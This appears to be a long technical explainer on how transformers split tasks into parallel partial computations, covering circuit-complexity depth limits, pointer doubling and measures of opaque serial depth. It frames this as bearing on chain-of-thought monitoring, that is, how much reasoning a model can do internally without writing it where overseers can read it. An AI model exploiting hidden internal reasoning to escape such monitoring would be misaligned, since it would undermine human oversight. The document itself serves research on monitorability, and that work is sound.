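# Parallel Subproblem Solving in Transformers: How to Tell Whether a Model Splits a Hard Task into Concurrent Partial Computations

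## What parallel subproblem solving means inside a transformer

A transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all large language models, solves subproblems in parallel when its earlier layers compute several partial results side by side and a later layer combines them. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the output of the layers below it, so the model can run out of layers before it finishes a long chain of dependent steps. Splitting the task into independent parts is one way to fit more of it into the same network. A correct answer alone does not show whether a given model does this, because that depends on its internal computations.

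The phrase "solve several subproblems in parallel" comes from *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, in which Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) used it to describe the early layers of a small model they had trained to find paths in trees. Whether a model works this way matters to anyone who checks the model by reading its written reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that a long enough chain of serial steps has to pass through the written text, and that the more reasoning a model can do internally, the fewer tasks force it to write that reasoning down.

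### From tokens to a prediction

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. Each token occupies one token position, and an embedding table turns it into a vector, a list of numbers that the layers work on. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, using vectors of 512 numbers and stacks of six layers. Later models are much bigger. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and the vectors in large models can contain tens of thousands of numbers, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

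Elhage and colleagues call the running vector at a token position the residual stream. A layer leaves this vector in place and adds to it:

xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here xₗ is the residual stream at one position after layer l, aₗ is the output of that layer's attention sublayer, and mₗ is the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP) sublayer. After ten layers, the stream is the original embedding plus twenty sublayer outputs. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, so the residual stream is a kind of memory.

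Attention moves information between positions. The sublayer consists of several heads. For each position, each head scores that position and every earlier one by how well the receiving position's "query" vector matches the source position's "key" vector. It turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one and uses them to take a weighted sum of the sources' "value" vectors. It then applies another linear map and adds the result to the receiving position's stream. A head that puts nearly all its weight on one earlier position in effect copies information from that position.

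Vaswani and colleagues set the scores of later positions to minus infinity before computing the weights. This step, now called the causal mask, gives those positions zero weight, so no position receives anything from the text that follows it.

The MLP moves nothing between positions. It applies the same function to each position's vector separately, and in the original design that function is

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

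or two linear maps with a simple nonlinearity between them. The intermediate numbers are the neurons, 2,048 of them in the original model. The MLP takes its input after attention has added its output, so a single layer offers two steps in a row: attention brings things together at a position, and the MLP can then combine them.

After the last layer, an output matrix turns the last position's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token. One run from input tokens to this prediction is called a forward pass. To generate text, a program picks a token from the probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again.

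### Why results come back down only as text

The forward pass can be pictured as a grid, with token positions as columns from left to right and layers as rows from bottom to top. A vector can affect the next row up in its own column, because the residual stream carries it there, and in any column to its right, because attention can copy from it. The causal mask blocks information from moving left, and no connection leads down.

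Every route from the input to the prediction thus passes through each layer once, whatever the length of the text. A prompt of ten thousand tokens has a thousand times as many columns as a prompt of ten, but the same number of rows. This makes parallel work attractive. *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It* (2025) concludes that a transformer without feedback can handle more complex problems only if it has learned a parallel algorithm, and that even then the algorithm's longest chain of dependent steps must fit within the network's depth.

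Information returns to the bottom row through the output token. The top-layer vector gives a probability distribution, the program picks one token from it, and that token's embedding enters the first layer at the next position. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) calculates that a token can carry at most the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size, or about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. This is very little compared with a vector of thousands of numbers, but every layer can then process it. Once a model has written "5", the next forward pass has 5 at the bottom of the grid and can use all its layers to work on it. Chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, repeats this process many times.

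Running another forward pass doesn't make a subresult (the answer to one part of the task, which a later step needs) available at an earlier layer unless the pass includes a useful token. The causal mask prevents a new token from changing the activations at earlier positions, so a subresult that first appeared at layer 30 of 40 still first appears at layer 30. Later positions can copy it, but they have only ten layers left to use it. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) makes the related point that the depth at which a transformer represents a state can limit how useful that state is for further inference.

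Some newer designs add another path from later layers back to earlier ones. Tirosh and colleagues feed a model's probabilities for its 1,024 likeliest next tokens back into the input, along with the chosen token. *Turbo Connection* (2026) describes a method that passes vectors from several upper layers back to several lower ones. In these models, a chain of internal steps can continue from one token to the next, so any argument based on a fixed number of layers needs reworking.

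### Counting operations and counting depth

The expression (a+b)×(c+d) has three operations. The two additions can happen at the same time, but the multiplication needs both sums, so the calculation takes at least two steps. The expression ((a+b)×c)+d also has three operations, but each operation after the first needs the previous result, so it takes three steps. With a=2, b=3, c=4 and d=5, the first expression produces 5 and 9 together and then 45, and the second produces 5, then 20, then 25.

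Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. It is two for (a+b)×(c+d) and three for ((a+b)×c)+d. Computer scientists have long distinguished depth from the total amount of calculation. Blelloch and Maggs, in *Parallel Algorithms*, call the total number of operations the work, W, and the longest chain of dependencies the depth, D, and define an algorithm's parallelism as W/D. Both expressions have three operations, so their parallelism is 1.5 and 1, respectively.

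The gap grows quickly with size. Adding sixteen numbers with a running total takes fifteen additions, each of which depends on the one before. Adding them in pairs, then adding the pair sums in pairs, and so on, also takes fifteen additions, but the longest chain of dependent additions is only four steps. So when a model answers questions with many operations in a single forward pass, that doesn't show that it can carry out many dependent steps.

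Both numbers describe a particular algorithm, and a model need not follow the one the formula suggests. It might expand (a+b)×(c+d) into ac+ad+bc+bd, which takes seven two-number operations at depth three. It might compute ((a+b)×c)+d as ac+bc+d and form the two products at once, even though the original expression looks like a pure chain. It might also have memorised the answer. One arithmetic operation need not correspond to one layer either, since a network may need several layers for a single sum. The expression alone can only suggest which subresults to look for.

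### Three conditions

A model solves subproblems in parallel, in the sense that matters here, if a forward pass meets three conditions:

1. Distinctness: the pass produces at least two subresults, each the answer to a different part of the task.
2. Independence: none of these subresults needs another as an input.
3. Overlap: the subresults form over overlapping layers, and a later step then combines them.

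The definition has to be this specific because every transformer computes in parallel in a trivial sense. The hardware processes all the positions of a prompt together, and all the heads of a layer together, whatever the task. Blelloch and Maggs distinguish the parallelism in an algorithm from a machine's ability to do many operations at once, and the claim about subproblems concerns the algorithm. The definition includes the combining step for a similar reason. A model working on a sum presumably also keeps track of grammar and formatting, but that doesn't make the arithmetic parallel.

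Subresults can be computed in parallel if they are independent, meaning that none depends on the value of another. The expression ((2+3)×4)+5 is instead a serial chain, because each step uses the previous result. A model that follows the formula has to compute 5 at some layer, 20 at a higher layer and 25 at an even higher one. Independent subresults can still share inputs. In (a+b)×(a−b), both brackets use a and b, but neither depends on the other's value.

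Requiring overlap also rules out independent subproblems that a model solves one after the other. Suppose a model computes 2+3 in layers 4 to 6 and 4+5 in layers 10 to 12. The sums are independent, but computing them this way uses as much depth as a chain of dependent steps would. This case is easy to mistake for parallel computation because the residual stream keeps what layers add to it. The 5 from layer 6 may well still be there at layer 12, next to the new 9, and a linear probe (a simple classifier trained to recover a quantity from a vector) could find both. Finding both subresults in a higher layer is therefore little evidence that they formed in overlapping layers.

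Redundancy, where several routes lead to the same answer, fails on distinctness. Two heads might both contribute to the value 5, or one part of the network might recall 45 from the training data while another part works it out. These routes run at the same time but do not divide the task. If an experimenter disables one, the model may still reach the answer through the other, whereas disabling the only source of a factor leaves the multiplication without an input it needs. Real networks can combine redundancy with parallel subproblem solving. A model could compute 5 twice and 9 once, in which case disabling one source of the 5 would do no harm and the two sums would still be parallel subresults.

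### Across positions, or within one

A transformer can hold the results of parallel subproblems in two places. As a simplified example, a model has to complete "(2+3)×(4+5)=" without writing any steps, and each number is a single token.

The model could spread the work over token positions. At the first closing bracket, attention gathers the 2 and the 3, and an MLP forms their sum. In the same layers, at the second closing bracket, attention gathers the 4 and the 5, and the MLP forms 9. A few layers up, a head at the equals sign copies both sums into that position's stream, and another MLP multiplies them. Because of the mask, the 9 cannot form to the left of the last number it depends on. The closing brackets are convenient places to store the sums because the model no longer needs the brackets' own content. Brinkmann and colleagues call such positions register tokens, and found that their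 tree-searching model stored partial paths in them.

The model could instead do everything at the equals sign. Attention heads bring in all four numbers, different neurons in one MLP compute the sums 5 and 9, and the MLP writes both to the same vector, each along its own direction. Elhage and colleagues explain why a single vector can hold both sums. The heads in a layer run independently, and their outputs are added together. Each head works in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to separate parts of the residual stream without interfering with each other.

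The architecture guarantees that two subresults formed entirely within the same sublayer can't depend on each other. All the heads in a layer receive the residual stream as it was before that layer's attention, so none can use what another adds there. The same is true of the neurons in one MLP.

Storing subresults at different positions gives the model more room as the text gets longer, because each position has its own vector, but an attention head has to fetch a subresult before an MLP can combine it with the others. Subresults at the same position don't need to be fetched, but they share one vector with everything else the model keeps there. That vector gets crowded because many neurons write to it. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier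 layers outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one.

Subproblems are easier to study separately when the model computes them at different positions. Replacing the whole vector at one bracket with the vector from a run on another sum (activation patching) should change one subresult but not the other. When the model computes both sums at a single position, the same experiment requires knowing which heads, neurons or directions carry which sum, and a mistake changes both subresults.

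A model can also mix these arrangements, which makes it misleading to examine only one position. For example, it might compute the 5 at the first bracket and the 9 at the equals sign, both in layer 6. The earliest an attention head can copy the 5 to the equals sign is layer 7. Someone who examined only the equals sign would see the 9 appear before the 5, and could easily mistake two parallel sums for sequential ones.

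## Working out what a fixed number of layers can compute

Complexity theory, which classifies computational problems by the resources they need, describes more exactly how a fixed number of layers limits a forward pass. Some theorems concern tasks that a fixed number of layers can't solve once the input is long enough. Others show that some tasks that look like long chains of steps need surprisingly few layers.

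### Threshold circuits and TC⁰

The theorems describe a forward pass as a circuit, which is a loop-free network of gates. Each gate computes one bit from input bits or the outputs of earlier gates, and the last gate gives the answer. The circuit's size is its number of gates, which corresponds to total work. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which corresponds to serial depth.

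Each gate in a threshold circuit takes any number of bits and outputs 1 if at least k of them are 1 or, in another version, if at most k of them are. An "at least" gate is an OR when k = 1 and an AND when k equals the number of inputs. An "at most 0" gate with a single input is a NOT. These gates suit transformers because an attention head that spreads its weight evenly over the earlier positions computes an average, which an MLP can compare with a threshold.

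Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so solving a problem for inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length n. TC⁰ is the class of yes-or-no problems that can be solved by a family of threshold circuits whose depth is the same for every n and whose number of gates grows at most polynomially in n. Deciding whether most of n bits are 1 is in TC⁰ because a single threshold gate can do it for any n. Theorists usually also require that a simple program can generate the circuit for each n, because otherwise a designer could hard-code the answers to problems that no algorithm can solve.

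Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that anything a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute in one forward pass is in TC⁰, provided that its numerical precision grows only in proportion to log n. That is enough bits to store the address of any position in the text. At this precision, a threshold circuit of constant depth can do all the arithmetic in a layer, including attention's sums over n positions. Stacking 32 such layers makes the circuit deeper, but its depth still doesn't depend on n. The proof doesn't cover a model that reads back its own output, as in chain of thought.

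### Limits that depend on unproved conjectures

If transformers are inside TC⁰, they can't solve any problem outside it, but showing that a particular problem is outside TC⁰ requires a separate proof. No such proof exists for any problem in P, the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time, although most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than P.

Graph connectivity is the standard example. The task is to decide, from a list of links between nodes, whether a path joins two given nodes. For undirected graphs, this problem is complete for L, the class of problems solvable with memory that grows logarithmically with the size of the input, which means that simple translations turn every other problem in L into this one. If a fixed-depth transformer could solve connectivity for graphs of every size, TC⁰ would therefore contain all of L. So no fixed-depth transformer can do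 this if TC⁰ does not contain L, which is widely believed but unproven.

The limit on composing permutations depends on another conjecture. An example of the task is tracking the positions of five cups in a row through a long list of instructions, each of which rearranges them. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) showed in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that no transformer with constant depth, polynomial width and logarithmic precision can do this for arbitrarily long lists unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, the class of problems solvable by polynomial-size circuits with two-input gates and logarithmic depth.

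Even if both conjectures are true, the limits apply only to exact solutions on large enough inputs. For any single input size, a big enough network could store a table of all the answers. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that transformers may solve such problems easily when n is small. Testing whether a model can find a path in a twelve-node graph without CoT therefore can't contradict or confirm the theorems.

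### Sixteen hops in four doublings

Suppose a model is given a staff list in which each line names a person and their manager, and managers are always listed above the people they manage. The model must find who is sixteen levels above a certain employee. We number the employee 0, their manager 1, and so on up to 16. The list contains only names, not these numbers, and other staff appear in between, so the model can't find the answer by counting lines.

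Suppose a prompt lists each employee and their manager on a separate line, and the task is to find the manager sixteen levels above one employee. The first manager is on the employee's own line. Going up one level at a time takes fifteen more look-ups, each of which needs the result of the one before, so it takes fifteen layers if a layer can do one look-up. Pointer doubling needs only four. Every line starts with a pointer to the person one level up. In each round, an attention head at every line follows that line's pointer and copies the pointer stored on the line it leads to. All the pointers have the same length at the start of a round, so each round doubles the length, and after four rounds they reach sixteen levels up.

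| Round | Employee 0's pointer at the start | Pointer stored there | Employee 0's new pointer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 → 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 → 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 → 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 → 16 | 16 |

This meets the three conditions for parallel subproblem solving. The stretches from 0 to 8 and from 8 to 16 are different subresults, neither depends on the other, and both form during the same three rounds before the fourth round joins them.

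The algorithm reduces depth by doing much more work. Until the first stretch is complete, it has not identified manager 8 as the person whose superiors matter, so every line has to work out its own eight-level pointer in case the answer depends on it. For a list of 100 people, that means up to 400 look-ups instead of fifteen. A transformer can handle the extra work because it processes all positions in every layer anyway.

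Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied this idea with strings of letters. A hop goes from a letter back to the most recent earlier occurrence of the same letter, then to the letter just after that occurrence. In baebcabebdea, the first hop from the last a goes back to the previous a and lands on the b after it. The second hop goes from that b back to the previous b and lands on the c after it. The k-hop task is to give the letter reached after k hops from each position.

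They proved that a causally masked transformer with one head per layer can do this in ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. For k = 16 this is 4 + 2 = 6. The first layer gives each position the letter before it, and the second finds the one-hop pointer. The other four layers extend it to 2, 4, 8 and 16 hops.

Sanford and colleagues also argue that the depth must grow in proportion to log k unless the network is very wide. Their argument depends on the conjecture that clusters of computers with limited memory need a number of communication rounds proportional to log N to tell one ring of N nodes from two rings of N/2. Such clusters can simulate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to its number of layers, so if a much shallower transformer could solve the k-hop task, the conjecture would be false.

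### What the trained k-hop models did

Sanford and colleagues then trained small GPT-2-style models, with two to six layers, on 100-token inputs with a four-letter alphabet. They drew the number of hops, k, at random from 0 to 16. Each extra layer roughly doubled the number of hops a model could handle. The two-layer model learned one hop but had an error rate of at least 10% on anything longer. The three-layer model kept its error rate within 1% for up to two hops, and the models with four, five and six layers performed well on up to four, eight and sixteen hops respectively.

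On sixteen hops, the four-layer model got 61% of tokens wrong. This is better than guessing among four letters, and Sanford and colleagues attribute the improvement to statistical inference made possible by the small alphabet and the model's large vectors. The six-layer model, which has exactly the depth given in the theorem, performed well on the same task.

They also looked at where the six-layer model's heads attended. On one test string, heads in layers 2 to 6 attended 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops back, compared with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 in the proof's construction. The hops get longer in higher layers but don't double exactly. Averages over ten strings showed a similar pattern. On the task the four-layer model failed, its upper heads matched no long hop. This is fairly good evidence that the six-layer model combines stretches of the chain, but it consists only of attention patterns, and a head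 can attend to the right place without the answer depending on it.

The depth threshold was also less strict in training than in theory. Doubling both the number of heads and the vector size helped about as much as one more layer. The vectors had at least 128 dimensions for an input of only 100 tokens, so the models may have avoided some of the hops by memorising parts of the string. A model that handles more hops than the formula allows for its depth doesn't necessarily use a better parallel algorithm.

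### Composing functions before the state is known

Hops can be doubled because they can be grouped in any way, so eight hops followed by another eight give the same result as sixteen single hops. Liu and colleagues applied the same principle to finite-state automata, which are systems with a limited number of states where the current state and the input determine the next state. A light switch is an automaton with two states and the inputs "toggle" and "do nothing".

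Running an automaton one input at a time takes T sequential state updates for T inputs. A transformer can instead treat each input as a function from old states to new ones and compose the functions in pairs. With eight inputs, the first round gives four functions that each cover two inputs, the second gives two that each cover four, and the third gives one that covers all eight. The model then applies that function to the starting state. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can run any finite-state automaton this way, with depth proportional to log T. They call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than T.

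As with pointers, the model has to compute more than the answer needs. It has to compute the function for inputs 5 to 8 before the state after input 4 is available, so the function must include a result for every possible state. The vectors in the construction grow in proportion to the number of states, and the MLPs grow in proportion to the square of that number.

Many automata need even less depth. To find whether a string has an odd number of 1s, an attention head can get the count by averaging over the string, and the MLP in the same layer can check whether the count is odd. Two layers are enough to track a walk of any length along a row of cells with a wall at each end. Liu and colleagues found constant-depth solutions for every automaton that doesn't contain a "non-solvable" group of permutations. The simplest kind of non-solvable group is the shuffles of five cups.

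One layer can compute whether a string of 100 bits has an odd or even number of 1s (its parity), even though the task looks like 100 dependent updates. In that solution, the model stores a count of the 1s instead of the running parity. A probe for the parity after each bit could therefore find nothing, even in a model that gets every answer right.

### How large a graph fits into 32 layers

Most of these results give depth only up to a constant factor, which doesn't help much with a particular model. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) gives a specific number of layers for graph connectivity.

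Their transformer reads an n × n table of links. For every pair of nodes i and j, it stores whether a path of at most one link joins them, then at most two, then four, and so on. Each doubling takes two layers. The first considers every triple (i, k, j) and checks whether i reaches k and k reaches j within the current length. The second checks, for each pair (i, j), whether any k met both conditions. Setting up the table and reading off the answer take another 18 layers, so the total is 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

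Turned around, this means that d layers are enough for any graph with

n ≤ 2^((d−20)/2)

nodes. For d = 32 the exponent is 12/2 = 6, which gives 64 nodes. Merrill and Sabharwal also mention 128 nodes for a 32-layer model, and that is correct too: 18 + 2×7 = 32. The formula gives a smaller number because it leaves a margin for rounding up the logarithm. Every two further layers double the size of the graph.

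The bound guarantees that suitable weights exist. 32 layers may also be enough for larger graphs, since a better construction might need fewer layers. However, an ordinary 32-layer language model may not be able to handle 64 nodes. The construction uses n³ extra token positions without content, one for each triple of nodes, or 262,144 for 64 nodes. Some of its heads also have to attend to later positions, which the causal mask in ordinary language models prevents.

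### Why extra positions don't replace layers

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, determined how far adding empty positions can make up for missing layers. They proved that transformers with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many of these padding tokens solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. Their 2022 theorem had shown only that fixed-depth transformers can't solve problems outside TC⁰, not that they can solve every problem in it.

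The proof translates each TC⁰ problem into a logical formula about positions in the text, such as "there is a position i such that, for most positions j, …". If the formula has k variables, the model gets nᵏ padding tokens, one for each way of assigning the text's n positions to the variables. The padding tokens evaluate the formula in parallel, each for its own assignment. A layer can evaluate a formula only after earlier layers have evaluated the smaller formulas inside it, so a formula nested ten deep takes ten layers in this construction, however much padding the model has.

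Padding a transformer's input adds positions but leaves the number of layers unchanged. Experiments with filler tokens can test whether trained models use the extra positions.

Adding layers has a different effect. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that, with padding, repeating the block in proportion to (log n)ᵈ times gives exactly TCᵈ, a class that allows threshold circuits with depth of that order. The class contains graph connectivity even at d = 1.

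These proofs use an idealised form of attention, where each head puts all its weight on the best-matching positions. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary softmax attention gives the same results, and that widening the vectors doesn't extend what a padded transformer can do once they are wide enough to tell positions apart. Precision and depth do matter. If the number of bits per value stays constant as the input grows, the fixed-depth class shrinks to AC⁰, whose circuits have AND, OR and NOT gates but none that count.

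Running a model many times doesn't replace serial steps either. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compares one long chain of thought with a majority vote over many short ones on a connectivity task with two candidate destinations. If TC⁰ doesn't contain L, a vote over polynomially many chains of constant length is barely more accurate than random guessing on large graphs. One chain of polynomial length can solve the task by writing out a search step by step. Merrill and Sabharwal note that a chain whose length grows only in proportion to log n is too short to take a model beyond TC⁰.

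### An unconditional limit, and where it starts to apply

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a depth limit without any unproved conjecture. Their task is to apply L functions in sequence. The prompt contains a table for each function, and each function after the first takes the previous result together with a key. The keys come at the end of the prompt. A decoder-only transformer (one with a causal mask, like most language models) with L layers can't solve this when

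H·d·p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where H is the number of heads per layer, d is the size of each head, p is the number of bits per value and n is the prompt length. With L + 1 layers, a very small model can do it.

Pointer doubling, by contrast, gets through sixteen hops with only a few layers because every pointer in the k-hop task depends only on earlier text, so all of them can form in advance. In the task of Chen and colleagues, the tables come before the keys, and the causal mask keeps information about the keys from reaching the tables' positions. The model therefore can't combine two functions there and has to wait until the end of the prompt. Without the mask, a depth proportional to log L is enough. The order of a prompt can thus determine whether a parallel solution is available, and moving a question from the end to the beginning may change what a model can compute in parallel.

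The limit applies only to prompts far longer than any existing model could process, so it cannot explain any failure of a deployed model. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) solves the inequality for the prompt length at which the theorem first applies, n = (H·d·p)^(2^(4L)). Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 layers, 28 heads of size 128 and 16 bits per value, so H·d·p = 57,344 and the exponent is 2¹¹². The prompt would have to be about 10^(10^34.4) tokens long, a number with some 2.5 × 10³⁴ digits. For the 64-layer Qwen-2.5-32B, it would have to be about 10^(10^77.8) tokens long. Even a one-layer model with the same heads as Qwen-2.5-7B would need a prompt of about 10⁷⁶ tokens.

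Kurtulush treats the theorem only as motivation and measures accuracy with and without chain of thought (CoT). On GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems that take two to eight steps, Qwen-2.5-7B got 23.1% right when it had to answer immediately and 91.1% with CoT. On the multiple-choice science questions of ARC-Challenge, it got 90.5% either way. Within benchmarks, accuracy without CoT also fell as the problems needed more serial steps.

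A shortage of serial steps would produce this pattern, but so could the total amount of work, because problems with more steps usually also have more operations. Kurtulush's matching of benchmarks to types of computation is also rough, and agreement with a second model's labels was low (a Cohen's kappa of 0.29, against a target of 0.7). No theorem implies that a model with 28 layers must fail at eight steps.

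### What can exist and what training finds

All these theorems are about whether suitable weights exist. Training might fail to find them, or find weights that do something else. In some cases it does better than the proofs. Merrill and Sabharwal trained models with 6 to 24 layers to track even permutations of five objects, and recorded the longest sequence on which each depth reached 95% accuracy. The depths followed the line

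d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

so each doubling of the sequence cost about five layers. Their general construction costs four layers per doubling and five more at the start. But on the fitted line, six layers are enough for about 23 permutations, for which the construction needs 25 layers. Counting the layers in a proof therefore doesn't show how few a trained model can manage with. Width was a poor substitute for depth: with six layers, doubling the width added only about seven permutations. These figures come from the best training run at each size, so they show what training can reach and not what it usually reaches.

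Liu and colleagues also trained models with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, including the permutations of five objects, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy. A model with 16 layers can't make 100 state updates at one per layer, so these models must have used some kind of shortcut. We can't tell which kind from accuracy alone, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that the models use the constructions in their proofs.

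The shortcuts were also fragile. Training was unstable, and accuracy sometimes fell after rising. Models trained on parity using sequences that averaged equal numbers of 0s and 1s got worse when that proportion changed, and accuracy dropped sharply on longer sequences. A model that counts the 1s would behave like this, since its MLP has learned "odd" or "even" only for counts that were common in training. When Liu and colleagues trained transformers to write out each state, with attention biased towards recent tokens, the models stayed accurate on these tests.

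The amount of training data can change the kind of solution a model learns. When Sanford and colleagues trained a six-layer k-hop model on only 1,000 strings, it did much better on three hops than a four-layer model, but its attention patterns showed no pointer doubling. Heads in layers 4, 5 and 6 each moved one hop back, so the model seems to have followed the chain one hop at a time, even though it had as many layers as the model that handled sixteen hops.

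## Measuring how much serial computation a real model has available

A model's number of layers is a rough guide to how many dependent operations fit into one forward pass, which theorems about growing inputs don't give for a particular model. But the number of layers depends on what counts as a layer. Normalisation, which rescales a vector before a sublayer uses it, could count separately, and an attention sublayer performs more steps in a row than a single matrix multiplication. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) avoid this problem in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* by counting simple operations instead.

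### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a model as a circuit whose gates work on numbers. One gate can add or multiply two numbers, pick the larger of them, or apply a function to a single number. Some points in the circuit count as interpretable. In an ordinary language model, these are the prompt tokens and the tokens the model writes. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that doesn't pass through an interpretable point, measured in the shallowest circuit that computes the same function as the model. The circuit's size must be at most polynomial in the model's parameter count, because otherwise a giant lookup table could replace any network.

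The serial path being measured ends when the model writes a token, so a ten-thousand-token chain of thought doesn't add ten thousand forward passes to the total. For an ordinary transformer, the total is the depth of one forward pass on the longest text it accepts.

Their small example is an MLP with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. The hidden neurons apply ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero.

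- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and applies ReLU (1 step), which makes 2.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies its four inputs by weights at the same time (1), adds the four products in pairs (2) and applies ReLU (1), which makes 4.
- The output neuron multiplies its four inputs by weights (1) and adds the products in pairs (2), which makes 3.

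The depth is therefore at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. With eight neurons per hidden layer, the network would need 80 multiplications instead of 24, but each sum would take only one more step, so the depth would be 11.

The same kind of count gives thousands of steps for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google:

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on depth, longest text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
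| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

This comes to between 173 and 188 steps per layer in all four models. The length of the text barely changes the total. In the 1B model, going from 1,024 tokens to 32,768 adds only 40 steps.

### Why 4,490 operations aren't 4,490 reasoning steps

Most layers in Gemma 3 1B attend only to the last 512 tokens, and each of these layers has a depth of 169 steps. Long sums account for 124 of those steps. For example, one entry in a query vector is a sum of 1,152 products, and adding them in pairs takes eleven steps. Each of these additions does much less than a step in solving a task, such as finding 5 and then multiplying it by 9. The 4,490 operations make up 26 layers with two sublayers each, so if every subresult needed its own sublayer, the model could compute a chain of at most 52 subresults.

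The figures are also upper bounds. Finding the shallowest equivalent circuit is generally intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the depth of one equivalent circuit, and a shallower one may exist. Their automatic calculator gives 5,728 for Gemma 3 1B, 28% more than the hand calculation. The calculator misses some simplifications, such as folding the addition of a constant into the sum before it.

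The bound on serial computation depends only on the architecture, so a Gemma model with random weights has the same bound as the trained one. The bound limits how long a chain of dependent operations could be, but a trained model may contain no useful chain close to that length.

### Deciding what counts as an interpretable step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the user choose the interpretable points. They suggest asking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning using the information at a point, or whether training pushed that point towards human-like text. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, turn the training criterion into a fixed rule. Their measure is NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth.

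Under this rule, a token ends an opaque path if it meets three requirements. Pre-training must have taught the model to produce human-understandable material at that point, which can include code or images. Virtually all the tokens the model can output there must have acquired their meanings in pre-training. Developers must not have modified the model to process the tokens as another kind of data, such as an encoding of its own internal vectors. Ordinary later training doesn't change whether a token qualifies, even if it makes the chain of thought unreadable. A developer can therefore calculate NLS depth before training starts, but a model that writes gibberish can have the same NLS depth as one with a readable chain of thought.

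Sheffield and colleagues also use more powerful gates. Each can compute any function of two 32-bit values, and a circuit can have up to 10²⁶ gates. Multiplying two activations by fixed weights, adding the products and applying ReLU takes one step instead of three. Gemma's activations have only 16 bits, so two of them also fit into one value. The layers that had a depth of 169 shrink to 73. The four layers that attend to the whole text have a depth of 79, and producing the output token takes another 32 steps:

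22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954

This is less than half the figure of 4,490 for the same model. The small MLP's depth falls even more, from 9 to 1, because with fixed weights its output depends only on a single number. Depth figures are therefore comparable only if they follow the same counting rules. For models with secret architectures, Sheffield and colleagues recommend reporting depth as a multiple of a public model's depth.

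### How depth has grown

For a standard transformer, NLS depth is roughly

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the size of the residual stream's vectors and S is the number of tokens. With 64 layers, 4,096-number vectors and 131,072 tokens, this gives 64 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 5,248. Doubling the vector size raises it by 5%, to 5,504, while doubling the number of layers doubles it.

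Sheffield and colleagues found that NLS depth correlates strongly with layer count across open-weight models, and that depth has grown slowly in recent years. It rises roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters (those the model uses for each token), so a model with sixteen times as many is only about twice as deep. They project that if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, depth will grow about 22% a year and double every three to four years. No open-weight model that reasons in written text has an NLS depth above 17,000. The depths of closed models are not public.

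Two recent models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3, have much more depth per layer than the others. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeatedly normalises a set of sixteen numbers, and it runs this procedure twice in each of its 61 layers. Each run adds 100 steps, for a total of 12,200. The procedure has no learned parameters and takes in only those sixteen numbers, so it can't do any hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call the inclusion of these steps a flaw in their definition. They take Kimi-K3's extra depth more seriously because it comes from attention layers that carry information forward in a hidden state.

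### Recurrent and latent-reasoning designs

Depth grows much faster when a model can pass unreadable vectors back to its earlier layers or along a chain from token to token.

| Design | What happens without an interpretable step | Effect on opaque depth |
|---|---|---|
| Looped transformer | The model repeats its layers k times before each token | About k times as much |
| Recurrent network | Each position updates a hidden state from the previous position | Grows with layers plus tokens |
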